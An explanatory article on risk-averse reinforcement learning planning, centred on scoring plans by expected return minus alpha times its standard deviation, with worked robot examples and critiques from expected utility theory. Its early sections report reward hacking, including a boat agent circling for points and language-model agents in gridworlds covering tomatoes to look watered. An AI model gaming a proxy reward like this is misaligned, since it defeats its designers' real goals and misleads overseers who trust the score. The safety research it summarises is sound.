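# Risk-averse planning in reinforcement learning: expected return minus alpha times its standard deviation

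## What the agent predicts and why an average hides its doubt

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent chooses actions one after another and collects a numerical reward as it goes. An agent normally picks the plan with the highest expected total reward. A risk-averse agent also marks a plan down if its total could vary widely. One simple way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the expected total. The penalty is a fixed non-negative number, alpha, times the standard deviation that the agent predicts for the total.

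Researchers in AI safety took up risk-averse planning because the rewards people write for agents are often wrong, and an agent that is uncertain about its reward should ideally be careful. Under the normal objective, this uncertainty mostly doesn't make the agent careful, for a reason that a line of algebra can show.

### Returns and their spread

The standard description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the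 agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what return G a plan will produce. It can have a predictive distribution, the probabilities it assigns to the plan's possible returns, taking into account everything it doesn't know.

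A robot stands at a fork with two routes to a charging station. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting. The long route takes four steps over firm ground, so its return is always 6. The short route takes two steps but ends in a muddy patch, where one time in ten the robot gets stuck and never arrives. The short route therefore returns 8 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

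- Mean: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7
- Variance: 0.9 × (8 − 7)² + 0.1 × (−2 − 7)² = 0.9 + 8.1 = 9
- Standard deviation (SD): √9 = 3

The variance is in squared points, but its square root, the SD, is in points, so it is easier to compare with the mean. A risk-neutral agent considers only the mean, so it takes the short route, which has a mean of 7 rather than 6. Many people would not if the points stood for something that mattered to them. Koenig (2012) observes in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* that human decision makers facing huge wins or losses are typically risk-averse, meaning that they accept a lower expected total reward in exchange for less variance.

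### When the written reward is wrong

In practice, somebody chose the points that we have so far taken as given. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the imperfect stand-in that the agent receives or learns. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) names two common sources of proxies: human preference data, which can be noisy and inconsistent, and objectives that a designer writes by hand.

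A side effect is harm that an agent does while pursuing its task because the proxy reward does not account for that harm. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass where possible, but she never thinks of lava. When the robot comes upon lava, her terrain classifier, which was not trained on it, produces meaningless output. The reward for crossing is therefore arbitrary, and the robot may well drive in. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain why fixing such gaps one at a time is impractical. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over a vase, but a large environment contains a great many other things the agent could damage, and an agent whose objective covers only its task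 will cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy reward in a way that does badly on the true reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual example, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

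The two failures overlap, but the proxy reward is wrong in a different way in each. It has no sensible value for lava, but it gives the boat a high reward for circling.

Formal definitions of hacking differ. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose a house has three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner when clean, and the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2). If the agent may use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so from the label a designer learns that trouble is possible but not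 how likely it is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition based on outcomes, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this definition, the proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

An experimenter needs access to both rewards to measure the gap between them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides small grid environments in which the agent sees one reward function while a second, hidden one measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In its version of the boat race, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and it earns as much by stepping back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the track.

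Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these grids to language models. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop and had a hidden score of 12.66, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had a hidden score of 48.42. GPT-5-mini also collected less visible reward, 9.43 against 24.07, so its loop is a poor example of reward hacking. Other grids gave clearer cases. In the tomato-watering grid, the agent can put a bucket over its head so that every plant looks watered, and GPT-5-mini had a visible score of 13.26 and a hidden one of 3.41. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores.

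### Why doubt drops out of the average

Suppose the agent treats its reward as possibly wrong and assigns probabilities to a range of hypotheses about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this with rewards that are linear in features. The reward of a trajectory is w·φ, where φ is a list of measured facts about the trajectory and w is a list of weights that set how much each fact counts. The agent can compute φ but is unsure of w.

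In this version of the fork example, a patch of unfamiliar terrain replaces the mud. The robot can cross it without trouble, and the only uncertainty is what the designer would think of that. Three features describe each route: whether the robot arrives, how many steps it takes, and how many unfamiliar cells it enters. The short route has φ = (1, 2, 1) and the long route has φ = (1, 4, 0). The first two weights are 10 and −1, and the third, u, is unknown. The long route returns 6, as before, and the short route returns 8 + u.

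The expected return of a plan is E[w·φ]. The features are fixed once the plan is fixed, so the expectation passes through to the weights:

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

The right-hand side is the return of the same plan under the average weights, so it depends on the agent's beliefs only through that average. The following three robots have very different beliefs about the terrain.

| What the robot believes about u | Possible returns of the short route | Mean | SD |
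|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for certain | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 8 or −2 | 7 | 3 |
| +49 (50%) or −51 (50%) | 57 or −43 | 7 | 50 |

If they are risk-neutral, all three robots take the short route, even though the last one predicts a 50% chance that it will do something terrible.

The result holds for any reward function, not only for one that is linear in a given set of features. Each state-action pair can have its own feature, the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit it. As Skalse and colleagues note, the expected return of any policy is then the sum of rewards times visit counts, which is linear in the reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proved the corresponding theorem for planning. For a fixed policy with transition matrix T, the vector of values is (I − γT)⁻¹R, a fixed matrix times the reward vector R.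 Averaging over uncertain rewards therefore only replaces R with its mean, so the policy that does best on average is the optimal policy for the mean reward.

A planner that maximises expected return uses only the mean of the distribution over rewards. This helped Ramachandran and Amir, because it let them replace a difficult minimisation with an ordinary planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, had inferred a distribution over true rewards, and such a planner would have ignored everything in it except the mean.

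Averaging hides the agent's doubt because it turns probabilities into weights. An agent that gives even odds to two reward functions behaves just like one that is certain its designer wants an equal blend of them. These are very different states of knowledge if, for example, one function rewards building a dam and the other rewards leaving the valley alone.

Doubt can still change the average. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving an agent a prior under which random changes to the environment are more likely to be bad than good, so that it avoids having large effects. This would work on a risk-neutral planner, but only by lowering the mean. A flat penalty of the same size would produce the same behaviour in an agent with no doubt. The width of the distribution has no separate effect. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, states the general principle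 that the form of uncertainty an agent has to represent depends on whether its objective is risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-neutral agent that is uncertain about reward and will learn nothing more needs only the mean.

### When doubt still counts

That last condition, that the agent will learn nothing more, matters. The expectation passed through to the weights because the features did not depend on w. If the robot can learn about w and then change its route, the features do depend on w, and that step is no longer valid.

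A robot that learns u before it leaves the fork can choose its route accordingly. The robot in the middle row of the table has a 0.9 chance of learning that u is 0 and taking the short route for a return of 8, and a 0.1 chance of learning that u is −10 and taking the long route for 6. Its expected return is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8, which is 0.8 more than if it set off uninformed. For the robot in the bottom row, the expected return is 0.5 × 57 + 0.5 × 6 = 31.5, a gain of 24.5. The robot that is already certain of u gains nothing. All three robots are still risk-neutral, but how much expected return each should give up to learn u depends on how uncertain it is.

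*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models how a robot's uncertainty affects human oversight. The robot does not know an action's value to a human, U. It can take the action, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to decide. A rational human lets the action go ahead only if U is not negative. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot believes U could be either positive or negative. If the robot's belief about U is bell-shaped, the advantage of waiting grows with the standard deviation. The advantage shrinks if the human is likely to choose badly, so a self-driving car should not let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off.

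What if the information arrives only after the agent has started acting? Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that learns the true reward at some later time and can learn nothing about it until then. If the chance of learning it is p at every step, the best policy in the meantime is the optimal one for a substitute reward,

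R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. V*(s) is the best value attainable from state s once the true reward is known. The first term is the familiar mean reward. The second is an average of maxima, one for each reward function that might turn out to be true, and knowing the mean reward is not enough to compute it. It favours states from which the agent could still do well at many different tasks, so the agent has a reason not to smash things it might later need. As the expected wait for a correction grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the mean reward, and its doubt goes back to being idle.

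An agent that does not expect to learn in time therefore needs another reason to be careful, which the objective can provide. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises expected return minus β times the variance of the return; setting β to zero recovers the ordinary objective. At the fork, the middle robot would switch to the long route once β passed 1/9, because 7 − 9β then drops below 6. The bottom robot, whose return has a variance of 2,500, would switch once β passed 0.0004. Subtracting a multiple of the SD also penalises variable returns.

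The other remedy is to ask a human, which leaves the risk-neutral objective unchanged. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests a language-model assistant that estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer to a question than by acting at once. It asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking and answering. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of user preferences, against 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model simulated the users, so real people might be less patient or less clear.

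Asking about the reward only helps if someone can answer before the harm is done. A penalty on spread works without such a person, but the agent learns nothing from it about the terrain's reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines the two methods. The agent first queries its designer to narrow down the true reward, then plans with a penalty on the remaining variance.

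## The rule: expected return minus alpha times its standard deviation

An agent that follows the mean-minus-SD rule gives every available plan a score,

J = mean(G) − α · SD(G)

and carries out the plan with the highest score. The mean and the SD both come from the agent's predictive distribution for the return G, and the designer sets the risk weight α in advance. At α = 0 the agent is risk-neutral.

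At the fork, the muddy short route has a mean return of 7 and a standard deviation of 3, so its score is 7 − 3α. The long route always returns 6, so it scores 6 for any α. A robot with α = 0.2 takes the short route, which scores 6.4, but at α = 0.5 that score falls to 5.5 and the robot takes the long route.

The standard deviation in the formula is that of the total return. A plan that is certain to give rewards of 0 and 10 on alternate steps has a fixed total return, so the agent subtracts nothing, even though the rewards vary. Some methods do penalise that variation. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) replaces the variance of the return with the variability of the reward from step to step, for domains where short-term swings are themselves a problem.

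### From portfolios to policies

The idea comes from finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz introduced portfolio selection, in which an investor divides money among assets by weighing the whole portfolio's expected return against its variance. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, describe the classical objective as expectation minus weighted variance. In 1966 William Sharpe proposed dividing the expected profit by its standard deviation, a ratio that mutual funds now routinely report.

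Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed both. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) list four objectives for an agent: the highest mean with a cap on the variance, the lowest variance with a floor under the mean, the highest Sharpe ratio, and the highest mean minus a constant times the SD, which is J. They chose this family partly because people already use it and seem to understand variance well. The main alternative at the time was an exponential utility function, and they considered its coefficient hard to set by intuition.

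The usual reason for an agent to care about the spread of its returns, given by Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) in *Reinforcement Learning*, is that it may use its policy only a few times. Over thousands of runs the average return settles near the mean, but the return from a single run can be far from it. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate this with flights from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Aguadilla in Puerto Rico. The itinerary with the shortest expected journey takes 12 hours 21 minutes on average, but it has an 8 percent chance of lasting 22 hours. Another takes less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99 percent probability. Someone with an important meeting to attend might well choose the second.

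### Alpha as a price and as a hurdle

If a change to a plan raises its mean by Δm and its SD by Δs, the score changes by Δm − αΔs, so the change is worth making only if Δm exceeds αΔs. Each additional unit of SD requires more than α additional units of mean to offset it. A robot with α = 0.5 would give up as much as 1.5 points of the muddy route's mean of 7 for a guaranteed return of 5.5.

The same coefficient also sets a hurdle. If the robot can stay where it is for a certain return of 0, that option scores 0, and a plan beats it when

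mean(G) − α · SD(G) > 0, or equivalently mean(G)/SD(G) > α.

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the Sharpe ratio, so α is the ratio that a plan must exceed before the agent prefers it to a certain return of 0. The muddy route has a ratio of 7/3, about 2.33. If it were the only way to the charger, a robot with α = 2 would set out and a robot with α = 3 would stay put. When the safe option returns c instead of 0, the test becomes (mean(G) − c)/SD(G) > α. If the safe option is the long route, c is 6 and the muddy route's ratio is 1/3.

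The plan with the highest Sharpe ratio does not always have the highest J. A plan with a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.1 has a Sharpe ratio of 10, far above the muddy route's, but at α = 1 its J is only 0.9, while the muddy route's is 4. An agent that maximised the ratio would choose the small, nearly certain gain. The ratio also grows without limit as the SD approaches zero, and to optimise it Tamar and colleagues have to assume that the variance always stays above some positive number, which is not necessary for optimising J.

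### Alpha as a lower bound

J lies α standard deviations below the mean. If the return is normally distributed, J is the 5 percent quantile at α = 1.645, so the return has a 5 percent chance of falling to J or below. At α = 2 the chance is 2.3 percent.

Moldovan and Abbeel point out that if an agent repeatedly revisits the same states over a long horizon, its return is close to normally distributed, because it is the sum of rewards from many independent stretches. The return of a robot that makes one trip past one patch of mud is not close to normal, because it has only two possible values.

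Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution that has a mean and a variance. Let D = mean(G) − G be the amount by which the return falls short of its mean. D averages zero and has variance SD². The return is at J or below exactly when D is at least α · SD. Now take any positive number u. Whenever D is at least α · SD, (D + u)² is at least (α · SD + u)². The chance of this happening, multiplied by (α · SD + u)², therefore can't exceed the average of (D + u)², which is SD² + u². Dividing gives

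P(G ≤ J) ≤ (SD² + u²) / (α · SD + u)²

This holds for every u, and the right-hand side is smallest at u = SD/α, where it equals 1/(1 + α²). For any distribution, the chance that the return is J or lower is therefore at most 50 percent at α = 1, 20 percent at α = 2 and 10 percent at α = 3.

A designer can also decide what chance of the return falling below expected return minus α times its standard deviation is acceptable, then calculate the α that guarantees it. *Is being `Robust' beneficial?* (2019), a study of portfolios in the Indian market, gives one formula for normally distributed returns and another for returns with any distribution, and the two produce very different values of α.

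| Acceptable chance of falling to J or below | α if the return is normal | α for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |

A designer who sets α = 1.645 and expects a 5 percent failure rate could see a rate as high as 27 percent if the return isn't normally distributed. The muddy route exactly meets its bound in the right-hand column, so the bound isn't needlessly strict. At α = 3 the route's score is 7 − 9 = −2, and the robot has a 10 percent chance of ending up with −2.

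### Alpha as a worst case

Suppose the agent trusts its estimates of the mean and the SD but not the shape of the distribution. It might then judge a plan by its quantile at some tail level e, the return that it falls to or below with probability e, and assume the least favourable shape. Setting Cantelli's bound 1/(1 + α²) equal to e and solving gives

α = √((1 − e)/e)

and J is then the lowest value that the quantile can have. No smaller coefficient would do, as *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) proves. The least favourable shape has just two outcomes: a bad one with probability e that lies α standard deviations below the mean, and a mildly good one with the remaining probability. For e = 0.1, a mean of 7 and an SD of 3, the two outcomes are −2 and 8, which is the muddy route.

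The tail average, the mean return over the worst fraction e of outcomes, leads to the same coefficient. Suppose the mean of these worst outcomes is d below the overall mean. The remaining outcomes must then average ed/(1 − e) above the overall mean. The difference between the two groups' means contributes e·d² + (1 − e)·(ed/(1 − e))² to the variance, which simplifies to d² · e/(1 − e). This can't exceed the total variance, SD², so d is at most SD · √((1 − e)/e).

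*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for planning against the least favourable distribution, proves both results and a more general one. The general result covers any measure of risk that depends only on the distribution, moves one for one when a constant is added, and scales with the size of the stakes. The worst case of such a measure over all distributions with a given mean and variance is the mean adjusted by a fixed multiple of the SD. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (2016) derives that multiple for a wide class of measures. Designers who know only the mean and the SD and plan for the worst case would therefore use the same rule even if they disagreed about which of these measures is right, and would differ only over α.

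If the agent knows the shape of the distribution, this worst case can be much too pessimistic. A plan that returns 6 with probability 0.9 and 16 with probability 0.1 also has a mean of 7 and an SD of 3, so at α = 3 it too scores −2, although it never returns less than 6. An agent can even reject such a plan for one that never returns more. The next section discusses how serious this objection is.

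Another kind of worst case starts from the agent's full distribution and allows for its probabilities to be wrong. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022) consider all models within a certain chi-square divergence of the agent's own and look for the one with the lowest expected return. If the agent gives outcome i probability pᵢ and another model gives it qᵢ, the proportional change is wᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ − 1. The divergence is the average of wᵢ² under the agent's probabilities.

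Since w averages zero, moving to the other model changes the expected return by the covariance of w and G. A covariance can't be more negative than minus the product of the two SDs. If the divergence is at most α², the SD of w is at most α, and the expected return can fall by no more than α · SD(G). (Clavier and colleagues use the same symbol for the divergence limit and the coefficient, but the algebra makes the coefficient the square root of the limit.)

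At the fork, α determines how far the least favourable model raises the chance of getting stuck. With α = 1, the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the short route's expected return becomes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4, the same as J = 7 − 3. With α = 3, the robot is certain to get stuck and the expected return is −2. The chance can't go any higher, but J continues to fall. At α = 4 it is −5, which is lower than any return the route can produce. Clavier and colleagues show that J equals the worst case only for small enough α, and that beyond this it is a lower bound.

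The coefficient depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. For a normal distribution and a limit r on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives a coefficient of √(2r). *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) studies a portfolio problem with a limit of the same kind, and there too uncertainty about the model enters only as a single number multiplying the SD.

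### Where the agent changes its mind

Two plans have equal scores when mean₁ − α · SD₁ = mean₂ − α · SD₂. Collecting the terms in α gives the switching point,

α* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / (SD₁ − SD₂)

If plan 1 has both the higher mean and the higher SD, α* is positive. The agent chooses plan 1 when α is below α* and plan 2 when α is above it. If plan 1 has the higher mean and the lower SD, α* is negative, so the agent chooses plan 1 for every permitted α.

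Suppose the long route at the fork now passes a gate. Half the time the gate is open and the robot needs three steps, for a return of 7. Otherwise it needs five, for a return of 5. The long route still has a mean of 6, but its SD is now 1. The switching point is

α* = (7 − 6)/(3 − 1) = 0.5

At α = 0.25 the short route scores 6.25 and the cautious route 5.75, so the robot takes the short route. At α = 1 the scores are 4 and 5, so it takes the cautious one. Without the gate, the robot would have switched at α = 1/3. The gate makes the cautious route's return less certain, which raises the α at which the robot switches to it.

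The rule can also compare trained policies by their measured returns. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) trained a risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent on an eight-stage assignment problem, using a measure of risk other than standard deviation (SD). With fixed rewards, the risk-neutral policy averaged 2.4488 with an SD of 0.6076, and the risk-averse policy averaged 2.4320 with an SD of 0.5848. An agent following the mean-minus-SD rule would prefer the risk-averse policy if α were above 0.0168/0.0228, or about 0.74.

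With random all-or-nothing rewards, the means were 2.4515 and 2.4273 and the SDs were 0.8822 and 0.8713, so the switching point is about 2.2. This estimate is unreliable because when two plans have nearly equal SDs, a small error in either can move the switching point a long way. Even if each SD comes from 10,000 test episodes, the gap of 0.0109 between them is hardly larger than its sampling error of roughly 0.009.

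### Standard deviation or variance

Much of the literature subtracts a multiple of the variance instead, as *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* does with its coefficient β. If a change of units multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, the mean and the SD are also multiplied by c, so every plan's J scales by c and the ranking stays the same. The variance is multiplied by c², so rescaling the reward may change which policy is best under a variance penalty, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*.

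At the fork with the gate, multiplying every reward by 10 has this effect:

| Rule | Rewards | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD, α = 1 | original | 7 − 3 = 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 | long |
| SD, α = 1 | × 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 | 60 − 10 = 50 | long |
| Variance, β = 0.05 | original | 7 − 0.45 = 6.55 | 6 − 0.05 = 5.95 | short |
| Variance, β = 0.05 | × 10 | 70 − 45 = 25 | 60 − 5 = 55 | long |

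The mud, the gate and the robot's beliefs are the same in the last two rows. Under the variance rule, the switching point is the gap in means divided by the gap in variances. It drops from 1/8 to 1/80 between those rows, passing 0.05.

The variance rule also penalizes SD, but the penalty per unit of SD grows with the SD. Raising the SD slightly from s adds about 2s times the increase to the variance, so the penalty per unit is 2βs. With β = 0.05, that is 0.1 for a plan with an SD of 1 and 5 for a plan with an SD of 50. A variance penalty therefore deters an agent only slightly from small gambles but strongly from large ones, and what counts as large depends on the units of return.

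Within a single task with fixed units, the two rules are more similar than this suggests. Any plan that is best under the SD rule and has an SD of s above zero is also best under the variance rule with β = α/(2s). To see this, consider another plan whose SD is t. Its variance penalty minus the first plan's is β(t² − s²), which is at least 2βs(t − s) = α(t − s), the same difference under the SD rule. Since the other plan doesn't score higher under the SD rule, it can't score higher under the variance rule.

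The converse is false. Consider three plans: a certain return of 0, a moderate plan with a mean of 9 and an SD of 10, and a bold plan with a mean of 20 and an SD of 20. Under the SD rule, the bold plan is best until α reaches 1, when the agent switches to the certain 0. The moderate plan never scores highest, though under the variance rule it does for any β between about 0.037 and 0.09. A designer who wants such a compromise may not be able to get it by adjusting α.

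SD has also had mixed results as a training signal. Luo and colleagues compared nine penalties, including variance and SD, in a maze where every move cost 1 point. The shortest path crossed a cell with a random reward that averaged −1, and a slightly longer path avoided it. The variance penalty was hard to tune because it squares the returns, which made learning unstable. Agents with the SD penalty learned to take the longer path. They learned well when the random reward was normal or nearly normal, but less well when it was uniform or had a long tail.

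The same researchers then used a simulated lunar lander that received an extra random reward, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 100, for landing on the right. Agents trained with four of the other penalties landed on the left more than 80 percent of the time, while those trained with the SD penalty did so less than 60 percent of the time. The problem is probably in the learning rather than the objective. The extra reward makes the return much more variable without changing its mean, so an agent that could compute J exactly would have good reason to land on the left.

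### Carrying a coefficient from one task to another

α is a pure number, because the mean and the SD are both in units of reward. Moldovan and Abbeel mention this "consistent dimensionality" as an advantage over the variance objective. β is in units of one over reward, so a value of β means nothing until someone says how large the rewards are. If the designer only wants to change points into tenths of a point, the correction is simple: multiply the rewards by 10 and divide β by 10. It is harder to know what to do when a β that worked well in a boat race has to serve in a garden, since no exchange rate connects points for targets with points for tomatoes.

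A designer can use the same α in both tasks without changing its meaning. At α = 2, the agent in either task will give up two points of mean return to reduce the SD by one point, and its return has at most a 20 percent chance of falling to J or below. Adding a constant to every plan's return doesn't change the ranking, since it shifts every score equally, but it does change which plans pass the test against a sure zero.

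The best value of α can vary between tasks even when its meaning stays the same. Clavier and colleagues trained simulated robots with α between 0 and 5, then tested them with bodies between half and twice the original mass. The hopper handled these changes best with α at about 5, and the two-legged walker with α at about 2. Too strong a penalty lowered the average performance of a third robot, the half-cheetah. A penalty also raised average performance for the hopper and the walker, which the researchers could not yet explain.

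The influence of α also depends on the length of the task. If one task consists of n independent copies of another, its mean is n times as large but its SD is only √n times as large, so the same α has less influence. At the fork with the gate, a robot that had to commit in advance to one route for 100 independent trips would switch at α = 5 instead of 0.5. Under the variance rule, the switching point would stay at 1/8, because the variance grows in proportion to n, just as the mean does.

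## Whether the rule is a reasonable way to choose

The case for the mean-minus-SD rule depends on three premises: an agent should care how widely a plan's return could vary, the standard deviation measures this well, and subtracting a fixed multiple of the SD from the mean is an acceptable way to trade one against the other.

The objection to caring about variation at all comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and statistics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function u(G). In this theory, the shape of u represents any dislike of risk. If each extra point adds less utility than the one before, the agent will turn down a fair bet. If the designer's points already measured utility, an agent that also subtracted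 a penalty for spread would count the same dislike twice. But points rarely measure utility. A designer who writes +10 for arriving probably hasn't asked whether a 50% chance of 20 would be just as good. Risk aversion over points can therefore still be reasonable, though a curved u could produce it without using SD.

SD is a questionable measure because it treats good and bad surprises alike. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, makes this complaint about variance, which "also penalizes upside". Consider two lotteries:

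- Jackpot: 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0
- Accident: −8 with probability 0.1, otherwise 2

Both have a mean of 1 and an SD of 3, so an agent following the rule is indifferent between them at every α. A defender of the rule can reply that many returns are roughly symmetric about their mean, so penalizing deviations in both directions amounts to penalizing only the bad ones with a different coefficient.

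Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, describe the usual assumption in finance that an investor wants more compensation for each further unit of SD than for the last. The mean-minus-SD rule instead always requires α units of mean return for each extra unit of SD. This constant rate is justified if the ranking of plans should stay the same when the designer adds a constant to every return or multiplies every return by a positive number. A score that uses only the mean and the SD must then have a constant rate, because otherwise shifting or rescaling the returns would change the rate the agent applies.

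### Turning down a free ticket

An agent with α above 1/3 prefers a certain return of 0 to the jackpot lottery, even though the lottery never returns less than 0 and sometimes returns 10. For such an agent, the lottery's score of 1 − 3α is negative, while the certain return scores 0.

This violates first-order stochastic dominance. One plan dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given return, and more likely to reach some returns. The ticket has a 0.1 chance of reaching any return above 0 and up to 10, while the certain 0 has no chance. Every agent that maximises the average of an increasing utility function takes the ticket, however risk-averse it is.

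A bigger prize makes things worse. With a prize of y, the mean is 0.1y and the SD is 0.3y, so at α = 1 a prize of 10 scores −2 and a prize of 1,000 scores −200. If the chance of winning is p, the score is

J = y · (p − α√(p(1 − p)))

which is negative whenever the odds of winning, p/(1 − p), are below α². An agent with α = 1 refuses free tickets that are less likely than not to win. At α = 2 it refuses them unless the chance of winning is at least 80 percent. At α = 0.1 it refuses only those with a chance below about 1 percent. No positive α avoids the problem entirely.

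In *A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves* (1969), the insurance theorist Karl Borch made essentially this point about all rules based on the mean and the SD. Given any two different combinations of mean and SD that someone claims to like equally, he constructed two gambles with those values that nobody could sensibly like equally. In an example from Johnstone and Lindley, ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. Their means are 10 and 20, and their SDs are 15 and 25. At α = 1 both tickets score −5, and at any higher α the agent prefers A, although B pays 20 more for a win and loses no more otherwise.

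Borch concluded that indifference curves between mean and SD can't exist, and warned students that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far. The example shows that nobody can reasonably be indifferent between *every* pair of gambles with those means and SDs, but it doesn't show whether the rule works for a narrower class of gambles.

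The threshold of 1/3 follows from the worst-case reading of α in the previous section. In the least favourable model, the chance of winning the jackpot falls from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.3α, and J is ten times this chance. The chance reaches zero at α = 1/3 and would be negative for any higher α.

In general, the probabilities turn negative when some outcome lies more than 1/α standard deviations above the mean. The jackpot lies three above, which gives the limit of 1/3 on α. The agent can't rank a plan with no such outcome below one that the plan dominates, because the dominating plan's J is then a real average of its returns under some model. The dominated plan's average under that model can't be higher, and its J can't exceed that average. A designer who can list the possible returns can check whether a given α is safe. Plans with rare, very large payoffs fail the check.

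### The clash with expected utility

An agent that refuses free tickets can't be maximizing the expected value of any increasing utility function. The rule also breaks the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and C is some third option. Independence requires the agent to prefer the coin flip "A if heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", because the tails result is the same either way.

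An agent with α = 0.3 prefers the jackpot ticket, which scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, to a certain 0. If a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the ticket or nothing, the chance of winning 10 halves to 5 percent and the mean halves to 0.5, but the SD falls only from 3 to 2.18. The score is then about −0.15, so the agent refuses the coin flip. If someone flipped the coin anyway and the agent got the ticket, it would again prefer the ticket to a certain 0. This kind of inconsistency matters for agents that can replan.

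The cause is the way SD behaves when an agent mixes plans. The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means. Its variance, as Johnstone and Lindley show, is the weighted average of the variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the means. For the coin flip this is 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75, which gives an SD of about 2.18. The average of the two SDs is 1.5. The mixture's SD is higher partly because the means differ and partly because the square root of the average variance is larger than the average SD when the two SDs differ.

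An agent that maximises expected utility but judges every gamble only by its mean and variance, as the rule does, must have a quadratic utility function. For u(x) = 2ax − x², expected utility is 2aμ − μ² − σ², where μ is the mean and σ the SD. The function u peaks at x = a, beyond which more return makes the agent worse off. David Baron used this in 1977 to answer Borch. An agent with quadratic utility can be indifferent between tickets like A and B only if one of the payoffs lies past the peak, so the paradox disappears if no payoff can be that high.

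Baron's defence doesn't cover the mean-minus-SD rule. The combinations of mean and SD that an agent likes equally form arcs of circles under quadratic utility but straight lines under the mean-minus-SD rule. Independence implies that someone indifferent between two plans should also be indifferent between either plan and a random draw between the two, and Johnstone and Lindley derive the circles from this. An agent following the mean-minus-SD rule ranks such a draw below both plans if their SDs differ, so no utility function matches the rule over unrestricted gambles.

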